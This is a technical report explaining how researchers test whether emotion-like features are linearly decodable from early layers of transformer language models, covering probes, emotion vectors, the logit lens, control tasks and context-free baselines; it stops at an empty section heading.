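# Linear separability of emotion-like features in the early layers of language models

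## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which fragment of text probably comes next. It has dozens of layers between input and prediction, and each layer produces activations, which are long lists of numbers, one list for every fragment. Researchers find that these activations differ in regular ways between sad and happy texts, even within the first few layers. The differences are often regular enough that a very simple classifier can sort the texts by emotion just by adding up weighted numbers. This property is called linear separability. It is less clear what it means in the early layers. The activations there may represent the emotion of the passage, or they may hold little more than the emotional associations of the words just processed, such as the gloominess "funeral" has in almost any sentence.

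The observation slightly predates the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network, which reads text in order and updates a running summary as it goes, on 82 million Amazon product reviews. Its only training task was to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, without sentiment labels. One of its 4,096 units tracked sentiment. A threshold on that unit alone classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096. Fixing the unit at a positive or negative value while the network generated text made the reviews favourable or unfavourable, though some negative reviews still contained a favourable sentence. The network had only one layer, so comparing sentiment in early and late layers requires a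 deeper model, such as a transformer.

In this report, an affect-like feature is a property of a model's activations that tracks emotional content. "Affect" covers emotion, mood and tone. The term includes "-like" because decoding an emotion concept from a model's activations is no evidence that the model experiences anything. A pattern that separates grieving texts from cheerful ones carries information about the texts. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, includes the same caution about its own results.

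### One sentence through a transformer

Suppose someone types to a chat assistant: "Our landlord is evicting us on Friday, which is just wonderful."

The model first splits the message into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or pieces of words. These pieces don't always match units of meaning. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokeniser that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". No single token then represents the whole word, so the model's layers have to combine the pieces to form its meaning.

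For each token, the model looks up a vector in its token-embedding table. These vectors don't change after training, so "wonderful" starts with the same vector in a love letter and in a complaint.

From there on the computation is a long series of additions. Every layer adds something to each token's vector, and the running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. A layer makes two additions, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, write out in a form close to this:

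x′ = x + Attention(Norm(x))

x_next = x′ + MLP(Norm(x′))

Here x is the residual stream as it enters the layer, with one vector per token, and Norm is a rescaling step. Attention is the only part that moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head assigns a weight to the current token and every earlier one, mixes their vectors in those proportions, and adds the result at the current token. Heads can't draw on later tokens, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains, so a head can move information from "evicting" to "wonderful", which comes later in the sentence, but not the other way. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) then transforms each token's vector separately.

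After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the model so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Emotion is not part of this objective, but information about it helps the model predict the next token because, as Sofroniew and colleagues point out, a frustrated customer phrases a response differently from a satisfied one.

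Before the first attention step, the vector at "wonderful" depends only on that token and, in some models, its position. Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer with no layers, which can learn only which token tends to follow which. What enters the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A classifier that detects pleasantness at "wonderful" in layer 5 may therefore be picking up the token's entry in the embedding table, largely unchanged, rather than anything the five layers computed.

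### Which layers are early

Models differ in depth, so a layer number alone doesn't show whether a layer is early. Layer 9 is about a third of the way through LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, the 28-layer Meta model that Wang and colleagues studied, but only a fifth of the way through Google's Gemma 2 27B, which has 46 layers. No agreed cut-off exists for early layers. If they are roughly the first quarter, they are the first seven in the LLaMA model and the first eleven or twelve in Gemma. Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate this range for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the company has not disclosed how many layers the model has.

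Inconsistent layer numbering is a smaller problem, but it causes real confusion in this subject. In some papers "layer 0" means the token embeddings, and in others it means the output of the first block, which is one layer in the sense above (attention plus MLP). According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the library, which many researchers use, returns the embedding output first and then one entry per layer. A 28-layer model therefore yields 29 entries, and entry 0 is recorded before any layer has run. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, takes a vector after each of Gemma's 46 blocks and treats the embedding table separately. His layer 0 has therefore already been through attention once, and his layer 31 is entry 32 in the library's numbering.

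An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows why it matters what "layer 0" refers to. They instructed a model to respond with one of six emotions and recorded the residual stream at the last input token, which was the same in all six conditions. They computed a vector for each emotion, essentially its average activation minus the average over all six, and report that these vectors are already slightly separated at layer 0. This would be impossible if layer 0 meant the embeddings, because the same token has the same embedding in every condition. Their layer 0 is the output of the first block, so the separation must have come from the instruction earlier in the prompt, through that block's attention.

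### Valence, arousal and categories

One of the two main ways psychologists describe emotions is with continuous scales, such as valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense or calm it is). Excitement is pleasant and intense, contentment is pleasant and calm, fury is unpleasant and intense, and gloom is unpleasant and calm. Hollowell traces the scales to Charles Osgood's studies of word meaning in the 1950s, in which evaluation and activity were among the main dimensions of human judgement, and to James Russell's "circumplex" (1980), which arranges emotions in a circle on the two axes.

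The alternative is a list of categories. Wang and colleagues use the psychologist Paul Ekman's six basic emotions: anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust. Sofroniew and colleagues use 171 emotion words. Categories separate emotions that the two scales place close together, such as anger and fear, which are both unpleasant and intense.

The choice affects what a successful classifier has found. Happy and sad texts differ in valence, but they also tend to differ in arousal, and a classifier can use either. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) criticizes two-way labels for this reason, because they force the data into positive and negative and mix valence with arousal. Single words also seem to convey more about valence than about arousal. In static word embeddings, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, valence is among the main axes of variation and arousal is not,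 according to earlier work that Hollowell reviews. Happy against sad is therefore the test on which a bare list of words should already do fairly well.

### Linear separability

Write h for the activation vector of one token, or for the average over a text. In Gemma 2 27B it has 4,608 entries. A linear classifier has a weight for each entry, collected in a vector w, and an offset b. It computes

w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

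and the sign of the result gives the class, say sad if positive and happy if negative. The points where the sum is exactly zero form a flat boundary, a hyperplane. Two classes are linearly separable if some choice of w and b puts all of one class on one side and all of the other on the opposite side. If the sad texts lay in a shell around the happy ones, the classes would be perfectly distinct and no flat boundary could divide them. For more than two emotions the classifier computes one such sum per emotion and picks the largest.

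Real data rarely separate without error, so in practice linear separability is a matter of degree. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) count a feature as linearly represented if some W and b keep the expected error below a stated tolerance ε. For ordinary classification, the expected error is one minus the accuracy on new texts. A perfect score on the training texts may mean nothing, because in 4,608 dimensions a hyperplane can split any 4,609 points in general position, however they are labeled.

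Lee and colleagues also say that such a claim is well defined only for a given model, layer, feature and set of texts. Their best example is a model trained on move sequences of the board game Othello. Classifiers reached 99% accuracy at the fourth of seven layers when the stones were labelled "mine" and "yours", but only 62 to 75% when the same stones were labelled black and white. The lower scores alone might suggest that the model does not represent the board linearly. A poor result for "happy" against "sad" could likewise reflect the wrong choice of labels.

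The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. This is a stronger claim than linear separability. Its strong form, that every feature is represented this way, is almost certainly false for transformer language models, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes, but many individual features are represented in nearly this way.

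A direction separates sad from happy texts if, for any two texts that differ only in being sad or happy, the step from the sad text's activation to the happy one's always points the same way, though its length may vary. A boundary requires only that each step cross the same hyperplane, so the steps can point in different directions. Classes can therefore be separable without offering a direction that can be used for manipulation, as *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) argues for image models. Lee and colleagues also distinguish between forming a representation and using it. A classifier can establish that the information is present, but it takes an intervention to find out whether the rest of the network depends on it.

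### What an affect-like signal may track

In the landlord example, the token "wonderful" suggests delight, which is pleasant and high in arousal. Most people would read the passage as angry or desperate, which is unpleasant but also high in arousal. If the assistant's training has gone well, its reply will be calm and considerate, which is mildly pleasant and low in arousal. An activation at this token could track the emotional connotation of the current word (delight), the emotion in the passage as understood so far (anger), or the tone of the text about to be written (calm). A classifier trained to distinguish happy texts from sad ones would have trouble telling the word's delight from the reply's calm, because both are pleasant and separating them would require measuring arousal.

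In ordinary writing, the overall emotion of a passage, the emotion words in it, and the emotion of the next sentence usually match. A furious letter, for example, is full of furious words, and its next sentence will probably be furious too. A classifier trained on such letters can score well by detecting any one of the three.

OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) describes a single unit that seems to combine the sentiment of individual words, the sentiment of the sentence and information about the coming text. Its value shifted sharply at words such as "best" and "horrendous", which suggests that it responded to individual words. But in a sentence ending "got lost in the film", it moved in the negative direction at "lost" and then moved further at the end, although "in the film" carries no sentiment of its own, so it also registered something about the sentence. Fixing the unit's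 value changed the reviews that the network went on to write, which ties it to the coming text as well. The network was trained on product reviews, where word, opinion and next sentence usually agree.

Sofroniew and colleagues interpret their Claude results as showing that earlier layers represent the emotional connotations of individual words and later layers represent the rest. This is a natural guess for a transformer, but the architecture doesn't require that order. Attention runs in the first block, so the anger in the landlord message could in principle reach "wonderful" there.

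### Two senses of "before the output"

Researchers in this area often claim that affect is present before the model produces any output, but "before" is ambiguous. A 28-layer model that processes a 14-token message produces one residual-stream vector per token at each layer, or 14 × 28 = 392 vectors, excluding the embeddings. A vector can be early by depth, because it comes from a low layer, or by position, because its token precedes the first word of the reply.

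A vector can be early in position but late in depth, or the reverse. Wang and colleagues recorded states at the last input token, before the reply begins. The states from layer 27, the last layer, are early in position but as late in depth as possible, since they come immediately before the step that scores candidates for the reply's first word. A vector from layer 2 at the fiftieth token of a reply is early in depth, but the model has already written 49 tokens by then. A classifier that finds sadness in that vector may have found only the sad words that the model has just written.

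## How affect is read from activations

Suppose a researcher has 2,000 short texts, half sad and half happy, and wants to know whether the activations at layer 5 of LLaMA-3.2-3B (18% of depth) differ between the two. She can train a linear probe, which is a linear classifier fitted to the activations and their labels. Or she can compute an emotion vector by averaging and subtracting activations, which takes no training. Both methods produce a direction in activation space, but the two directions can differ greatly.

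### Training a linear probe

A researcher runs each text through the model and saves the residual stream at an early layer, such as layer 5. A 60-token text produces 60 vectors at that layer, but the probe takes only one, so the researcher keeps the last token's vector or averages all 60. Rescaling the vector's entries usually helps too, because a few tend to vary far more than the rest.

Next she sets 400 texts aside and fits a logistic regression to the other 1,600. Logistic regression converts the weighted sum w·h + b into a probability:

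p(sad) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The fitting procedure then adjusts w and b to make the following quantity as small as possible:

average of −log p(correct label) over the training texts + λ‖w‖²

The first term shrinks as the correct labels get more probability. The second term, the regularisation, penalises large weights. Without it, the weights would grow without limit once some hyperplane divided the training texts perfectly, because doubling w and b would push every probability closer to 0 or 1 and lower the first term again. She chooses λ by comparing a few values on part of the 1,600 texts, and uses the 400 held-out texts only once, at the end. The probe's held-out accuracy is the share of those 400 that it labels correctly.

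The training and test sets must contain different texts. If a probe is trained on individual tokens, all the tokens from one story must go in the same set, or the probe can score well by using details of that story. The size of the test set also matters. With 400 test texts and a true accuracy of 80%, chance alone can move the score by about 4 points either way, so a two-point rise from layer 3 to layer 5 may be due to chance.

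### Which token to read

In the early layers, the choice between the last token and the average largely decides what a good score means.

If a probe reads only the last token and every text ends in a full stop, the probe cannot beat chance (50%) before the first layer, because identical tokens start from identical embeddings. Any higher accuracy at layer 5 depends on information that attention carried over from earlier words. That information may be only the gloomy association of a word like "funeral", rather than the emotion of the passage.

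Averaging is different, because the probe is linear and the score of the average vector is the average of the token scores:

w·(h₁ + … + h_n)/n = (w·h₁ + … + w·h_n)/n

A linear probe on averaged word embeddings gives each word a fixed score and takes the mean. A probe on averaged activations can therefore do well at layer 0 or layer 5 without any contribution from context, so 85% accuracy there is weaker evidence of contextual processing than the same accuracy at a closing full stop.

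The token on which an emotion vector scores highest is a poor guide to where in a passage the emotion lies. Hollowell ran 47,274 documents through Gemma 2 27B and found the highest-scoring token for each of his 171 emotion vectors at layer 31 of 46 (67% of depth). For 90 of the vectors (53%), it was a numeral, a punctuation mark, whitespace or a function word such as "the". Random directions peak on such tokens about 66% of the time, so the emotion vectors do peak on content words more often than chance. The passages around the peaks also mostly fit the emotion.

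### Why separating the training texts proves little

Each activation vector in LLaMA-3.2-3B has 3,072 entries, nearly twice the number of training texts in the example (1,600). A hyperplane could therefore almost certainly separate the texts even if their labels were random.

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted how many labellings a hyperplane can produce. N points allow 2^N labellings with two classes. If the points are in general position, meaning that in d dimensions no hyperplane passes through more than d of them, the number of labellings that some hyperplane can separate is

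C(N, d) = 2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d) ]

In the plane, if no three points lie on a line, a straight line can separate all 2 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 8 labellings of three points and 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings of four points. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labellings it can't separate give one label to one pair of opposite corners and the other label to the other pair.

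As long as N is at most d + 1 (4,609 points for Gemma), the bracket contains every term of the binomial sum and the total is 2^N. The total stays close to 2^N well beyond that limit. Dividing the formula by 2^N gives the probability that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce at most d heads. For Gemma, this probability is practically 1 at 8,000 points, one half at 9,218 and practically 0 at 10,000. A perfect score on 8,000 training texts would therefore not be evidence that the activations encode emotion. This holds even though real activations bunch together, because general position rules out only exact coincidences.

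A probe trained on random coin-toss labels will classify only about half of new texts correctly, so a claim of linear separability needs at least above-chance accuracy on held-out texts. That isn't enough, because new texts from the same source share vocabulary and topics with the training texts. Researchers therefore add the baselines and control tasks described in the next section.

Hollowell reports that, in the Claude study, Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a logistic-regression probe to detect a character's lasting emotional state. Its scores on ordinary documents were very low, and even the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. The researchers attributed this to the probe overfitting to peculiarities of its training texts.

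### Building an emotion vector

For their main results, Sofroniew and colleagues averaged activations over short stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, in each of which a character feels one of 171 emotions. Claude wrote 12 stories for every pairing of an emotion with one of 100 topics, such as an eviction notice or a neighbour who wants to put up a fence, for a total of 205,200 stories. The prompt, which Hollowell reprints, prohibits the emotion word and its direct synonyms and requires gestures, bodily sensations, dialogue and setting instead. Hollowell generated a new set of the same size with the same prompt and read 300 of the stories. He judged that 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion, and none contained the emotion word. However, the prompt allows words like "sobbed" or "trembling", which are associated with an emotion but don't name it.

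The computation is short. For each story, average the residual stream at one layer over all tokens from the 50th on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Average the results over the 1,200 stories for emotion e to get m_e. Then subtract the grand mean, which is the average over all 171 emotions:

v_e = m_e − (m₁ + m₂ + … + m₁₇₁)/171

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being English fiction in Claude's style. It also removes the topics, because the 12 stories for each emotion cover the same ones, such as fences and evictions. It can't remove an interaction between emotion and topic, for instance if the frightened characters in the eviction stories tend to be outdoors at night and the angry ones are in the landlord's office.

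A vector built this way depends on the list of emotions. The "sad" vector represents sadness relative to the average of all 171 emotions on the list. That list leans towards unpleasant emotions, with 93 of the 171 on the negative half of the valence axis in Hollowell's analysis. A list with more cheerful words would shift every vector by the same amount.

Researchers score a new text by taking the dot product of v_e and the text's activation, or their cosine, which ignores vector length. Neither score includes an offset b, which can affect the results. Hollowell tested his vectors on twelve short messages, each written to suggest one emotion without naming it. The highest dot product didn't match the intended emotion for any of the messages, because some vectors score high on almost any text. When he subtracted each vector's average score over the messages, the intended emotion ranked in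 the top 15 of 171 for all twelve. He made this correction after the first test had failed, and he treats the result only as a clue.

### Removing what neutral texts have in common

The scores along these vectors sometimes moved for reasons that had nothing to do with emotion, so Sofroniew and colleagues added a cleaning step. They ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model and computed the principal components of the activations. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They kept the top components u₁ … u_k that together explain 50% of the variance and removed them from each emotion vector:

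v_e(clean) = v_e − (v_e·u₁)u₁ − … − (v_e·u_k)u_k

A direction along which neutral texts vary a lot probably carries something other than emotion, perhaps the difference between code and prose. Removing such directions reduced some of the token-to-token noise in the scores, but the qualitative findings also held without this step.

The neutral transcripts are not public, so Hollowell generated 500 dialogues with the published prompt, which excludes even pleasantries such as "Great question!". Cleaning with these dialogues removed 18% of the vectors' variance on Gemma. At layer 31, it slightly improved the match with human ratings: the correlation between the vectors' main axis and valence rose from 0.68 to 0.72, and the correlation between the second axis and arousal rose from 0.62 to 0.67. But when Hollowell built vectors from the token-embedding table alone, cleaning strengthened the match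 with valence and weakened the match with arousal. A study that reports only cleaned vectors from early layers may therefore have removed some of the information about affect.

### Two directions from the same data

An example with only two dimensions shows how a probe and a difference of means can disagree. Suppose the activations of sad and happy texts follow normal distributions whose means differ by δ = (2, 1). Both classes have the covariance matrix Σ = diag(4, 0.25), so the standard deviation is 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. There are equally many texts of each kind, and the boundary lies halfway between the two means. The accuracy of a direction w is then

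Φ( w·δ / (2√(wᵀΣw)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The numerator measures how far apart the classes are along w, and the square root measures how much each class spreads along it.

The difference-of-means direction is w = δ = (2, 1). This gives w·δ = 5 and wᵀΣw = 4×4 + 0.25×1 = 16.25, so the argument of the normal CDF is 5/(2 × 4.03) = 0.62 and the accuracy is 73%.

The best linear direction for such data is Σ⁻¹δ, the difference with each entry divided by the variance along that axis. Here this gives w = (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4). The product w·δ is again 5, but wᵀΣw is only 4×0.25 + 0.25×16 = 5. The argument is 5/(2√5) = 1.12, so the accuracy is 87%. With enough data and a weak penalty, logistic regression comes close to this direction.

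The cosine between the two directions is 5/(2.24 × 4.03) = 0.55, an angle of 56 degrees. The difference of means points from the average happy text to the average sad one. The probe's direction, (0.5, 4), puts most of its weight on the second axis, where the classes differ by less but more reliably. A researcher sorting texts should therefore prefer the probe. A researcher steering activations from happy towards sad has reason to prefer the difference of means, because a step along the probe's direction leads away from where the sad texts are.

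In the same example, suppose neutral texts vary in the same way as emotional texts do within a class. The first axis then accounts for 4/4.25 = 94% of their variance, so neutral-text cleaning with the 50% rule removes it. The remaining vector, (0, 1), has lost four fifths of its squared length, but its accuracy is 84% and its cosine with the best direction is 0.99. Cleaning is a crude substitute here for dividing by the variance. If the classes had differed only along the first axis, cleaning would have removed the whole signal.

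### The logit lens

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no labelled texts. It takes the model's last step, the one that turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and applies it to a vector from an earlier layer:

scores = W_U · Norm(h)

W_U is the unembedding matrix, with one row per token. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that using W_U to decode an intermediate layer is the same as setting the output of all the remaining layers to zero, because each layer only adds to the residual stream.

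Researchers apply the lens to emotion vectors as well as to activations. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their "sad" vector, taken about two thirds of the way through Claude, raises the scores of "grief", "tears" and "lonely", and that "desperate" raises "urgent" and "bankrupt". This is a useful check that a vector is related to its label. The same check mostly fails at layer 5, but not necessarily because emotion is absent there.

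At layer 5 of 28, the lens leaves out the contributions of more than twenty layers. These contributions are not zero on average, so the final step receives a kind of input it never received during training. Belrose and colleagues also found that the pattern of variation in the residual stream drifts from layer to layer, so the same information may lie along different directions in early and late layers. In two of the model families they tested, BLOOM and OPT (at 125 million parameters), the lens's top-scoring token was often the input token in more than half the layers. An early vector at "wonderful" would then return "wonderful", with no information about the landlord or the eviction.

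The tuned lens first passes the vector through a learned correction for its layer, A·h + b, trained to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final output. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares it with the logit lens in a 12-layer model. After the first layer, the top-scoring token is the correct next one 3.0% of the time with the logit lens and 9.0% with the tuned lens. After the last layer, both reach 39.0%. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), the logit lens gives mostly rare tokens in early layers, while the tuned lens gives mostly common ones. Most tokens in the vocabulary are rare, so a failed decoding would produce roughly the same pattern as the logit lens.

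*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) notes that a lens measures alignment with one fixed projection, not linear decodability in general. If sad and happy texts differ at layer 5 along a direction that barely affects any token's score, a probe can detect the difference, but even a perfect lens can't.

Hollowell applied the lens to each emotion's vector and measured how high the emotion's own word ranked among Gemma's 256,000 tokens. He calls the vectors effectively unreadable through layer 21 (46% of depth), where the median rank was still about 20,200. It fell to 5,400 at layer 23. A random ordering would give a median of 128,000, so 20,200 may already reflect some connection, although ordinary English words could rank fairly high for almost any direction. Part of the early illegibility may come from the normalisation step, which Hollowell included when he computed the ranks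 for each layer. This step multiplies some entries by as much as 82, which is appropriate for a full activation but distorts a difference between averages. At layer 31, including it pushed "guilt" out of the top five tokens for "guilty".

### How far the recipe changes the result in small models

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compares two ways of obtaining vectors for 20 emotions. In the first, the model writes ten stories per emotion, and Jeong takes the activation halfway through each. In the second, the model reads three prepared passages per emotion, and Jeong takes the activation at the last token. Jeong scores each method by the average cosine similarity between the emotion vectors, with lower values meaning the emotions are further apart. The story-writing method scored lower in all seven comparable cases, for example 0.357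 against 0.665 in SmolLM2 1.7B.

That result doesn't isolate the difference between writing and reading, because the token position and the number of texts also changed. Three passages are very few for an average. In the two-dimensional example, three texts per class would give a standard error of 1.6 for the difference along the first axis, where the true difference is 2.

Jeong also reports that the cosine between opposite emotions was not negative in any model. The lowest value for happy and sad was 0.322. One proposed explanation is that small models organise emotions less by valence, but the choice of baseline may be enough to explain the result. Jeong subtracted the average for neutral texts rather than the grand mean over emotions, so every vector retains whatever distinguishes emotional writing from neutral writing, and this shared component raises all the cosines. Subtracting the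 grand mean would make the vectors sum to zero, and twenty vectors of equal length that sum to zero have an average cosine of exactly −1/19.

In a second paper, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), Jeong tried to separate the causes. For each recipe, Jeong computed the cosine between every pair of emotions, then rank-correlated the lists from different recipes. A correlation of 1 means two recipes put the pairs in the same order of similarity, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

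| What differs between the two sets of vectors | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading passages or writing stories | 0.091 | 0.355 |
| Eight settings of the story-writing recipe | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| 16-bit or 8-bit numerical precision | 0.215 | 0.527 |

The eight settings include the number of stories, the token position, the layer, the chat formatting and the baseline subtracted. Most papers would mention them only briefly, if at all. Changing them all together removed almost all of the original ordering. Results were far more alike between two models read with the same method than between two methods used on one model. When Jeong used one reading method throughout, instruction-tuned models from five families agreed with each other at 0.74 to 0.92.

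The near-zero figures need some caution. The paper's text describes one side of that comparison as 8-bit, but a figure caption describes it as 16-bit, so the figures may reflect a difference in precision as well as in settings. The comparison also covers only two models, and nobody knows which of the eight settings is responsible. The precision result is probably due in part to each version of the model writing its own stories, since a small rounding difference can change one word and then everything after it. When Hollowell had Gemma read identical stories at 16-bit and 32-bit precision, the average cosine between matching vectors was above 0.9999.

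Jeong's most relevant measurement for the early layers comes from a comparison of four layers in SmolLM2 1.7B, which has 24. The average cosine between emotion vectors was 0.960 at layer 6 (25% of depth), 0.357 at layer 12, 0.407 at layer 18 and 0.930 at layer 24. Jeong attributes the layer 6 value to features of individual tokens, which would dominate at that depth. However, a high cosine doesn't establish that the emotions are indistinguishable at layer 6. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, yet the sign of the second entry distinguishes them. A large component common to all the emotional stories, which subtracting a neutral average leaves in place, would produce the same 0.960 even if the emotions were distinct. A probe trained at layer 6 and scored on new texts could test whether they are.

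## Checks that a probe has found more than words, topics or its own capacity

Suppose a probe at layer 5 of LLaMA-3.2-3B (18% of depth) correctly labels 86% of 400 held-out texts as sad or happy. Testing on held-out texts rules out a boundary that fits only the training texts by luck, but the probe may still have learned something other than emotion. It may be flexible enough to learn any label that goes with a recurring word or topic. It may amount to a list of sad and happy words, which would work without any of the model's layers. Or the sad texts may come from a few writers, and the probe may be detecting their writing habits. Researchers test for these possibilities separately, because ruling out one often doesn't rule out the others.

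### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to name the part of speech of each word from a network's activations. Such a probe can do well without any grammar. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that simply learns to answer "verb" for "walk". To find out how much a probe can learn this way, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and gave each occurrence of the word that same tag, whatever the sentence. "Walk" might be a preposition throughout. They call this a control task. Its labels mean nothing, but they recur, so a probe that can recognise words and memorise their tags will also be right about those words in new sentences. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

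selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The network was ELMo, a recurrent language model with two layers above its word embeddings. On the lower layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network used as the probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its extra tenth of a point on the real tags may reflect its greater ability to memorise. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, though the linear probe also memorised a lot to score 71.2% on random tags with 45 possibilities.

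On ELMo's upper layer, the linear probe did slightly worse on the real tags (96.6%), but its selectivity rose to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may have done slightly better on the lower layer because words are easier to identify nearer the embeddings. A transformer's early layers are similarly close to the embeddings, so an emotion probe trained on them is unusually likely to be recognizing particular words rather than emotion.

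A control task needs items that recur, so it can't be built from texts that occur only once. If each text gets a coin-toss label, nothing the probe memorises helps it on new texts, and subtracting its score on those texts only subtracts chance. A run with random labels can still expose a fault in the procedure, such as choosing λ on the test texts, which would lift the score above 50%. Some descriptions don't distinguish this kind of run from a control task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a control task as random labels on inputs and doesn't mention recurring items. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), on models that process images and text, gives each benchmark question a random answer from A to D. If no question recurs, the held-out score will be near 25% however much the probe can memorise.

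For whole texts, the recurring item can be a topic. A researcher could label each of the 100 topics in the Claude stories "sad" or "happy" by coin toss, so that every eviction story might count as "sad" and every fence story as "happy", and then test the probe on new stories about the same topics. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses similar controls for positions in a model's written reasoning. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. If labels were shuffled within each topic instead, and 80% of the texts about bereavement were sad, 80% would still be labelled sad, but the label would no longer depend on anything else in the text. The probe's score would then show how well the topic alone predicts the label.

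*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) criticizes control tasks because a lookup table would solve them perfectly, and because memory for words is a legitimate part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether the control score reflects the probe alone, after its prompting method reached 74.48% on random tags. A representation that identifies each word clearly makes random tags easier to learn. This can be useful in the early layers, because a high control score at layer 5 indicates that word identity is easy to read there.

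### Baselines that leave out context

A control task measures what a probe could memorise, but not how far words alone would take it on the real labels. To find that out, the researcher trains a similar classifier on the words themselves. A bag-of-words classifier sees how often each word occurs in a text and ignores the order. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) also gives less weight to words that occur in many texts:

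weight of word w in a text = (count of w in the text) × log(N / n_w)

Here N is the number of texts and n_w the number that contain w. With 2,000 texts, a word that occurs in all of them gets a weight of log 1 = 0. If "funeral" occurs in 20, each occurrence gets a weight of log 100 = 4.6. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, trained a TF-IDF classifier alongside their emotion probes, and its score was most of the way from chance to that of the probe on their best layer.

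A probe can beat TF-IDF even if the model's layers contribute nothing, because TF-IDF can't score a word that is missing from the 1,600 training texts. The language model was trained on far more text, and its embedding table probably places "wept" near "sobbed". A probe trained on texts that contain "sobbed" but not "wept" will therefore often classify texts containing "wept" correctly too.

The embedding-table baseline removes this advantage. Hollowell looked up the stored vector for every token in his 205,200 stories in Gemma's weights file, without running the model, and averaged these vectors in the same way as the activations. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) repeats the procedure in six model settings. The averaging and any cleaning have to match those used for the activations, or the comparison mixes the effect of the layers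 with the effect of different processing.

If a probe reads only the full stop at the end of a text, that token's embedding is useless as a baseline because it is the same in every text. A better baseline is an untrained network, which keeps the model's embedding table but has random weights in every layer. Random attention still carries a rough average of the earlier words to the full stop, so a probe trained on this network's output can beat chance even though the layers have learned nothing. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word embeddings, and a linear probe on its output identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% for probes on ELMo's trained layers.

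*Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) keeps the trained layers but removes the context by giving the model a single word as its entire input. If "wonderful" scores as pleasant at layer 5 on its own, the same score in the message about the landlord is no evidence that the probe responds to anything else in the message.

Subtracting a baseline from a probe's score can also hide a real contribution. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that a layer may hold less information about words than the embeddings do and still hold something about context that they lack. Say that averaged embeddings score 85% and layer 5 scores 84%. The layers seem to have contributed nothing, yet the two probes may fail on different texts. The remedy is to train one probe on the baseline vector B alone and another on B and the activation h joined end to end:

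gain = score([B; h]) − score([B; 0])

Suppose a linear probe scores 85% on the embeddings alone and 90% on a vector that joins them to the layer 5 activations. The extra five points come from information at layer 5 that the probe can't get from the embeddings. Hewitt and colleagues compared this method with subtracting the embeddings' score from the layer's score in two older language models. The two methods gave similar layer-by-layer results for sentiment. They differed more for parts of speech, because information missing from the embeddings lasted into deeper layers than subtraction had suggested.

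Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, expresses a probe's score as a share of the room above a baseline:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well a simple description of the input predicts the label, and the ceiling is how well the full input predicts it. Garg used these bounds to assess published probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations. The probes scored 0.94 to 0.98, but a classifier that used only short sequences from the conversation scored 0.92 to 0.98. The role-played users revealed these attributes in what they wrote, so the probes had almost no room to improve on that classifier. Stories written to convey an emotion could have the same problem.

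### Topic, style and author

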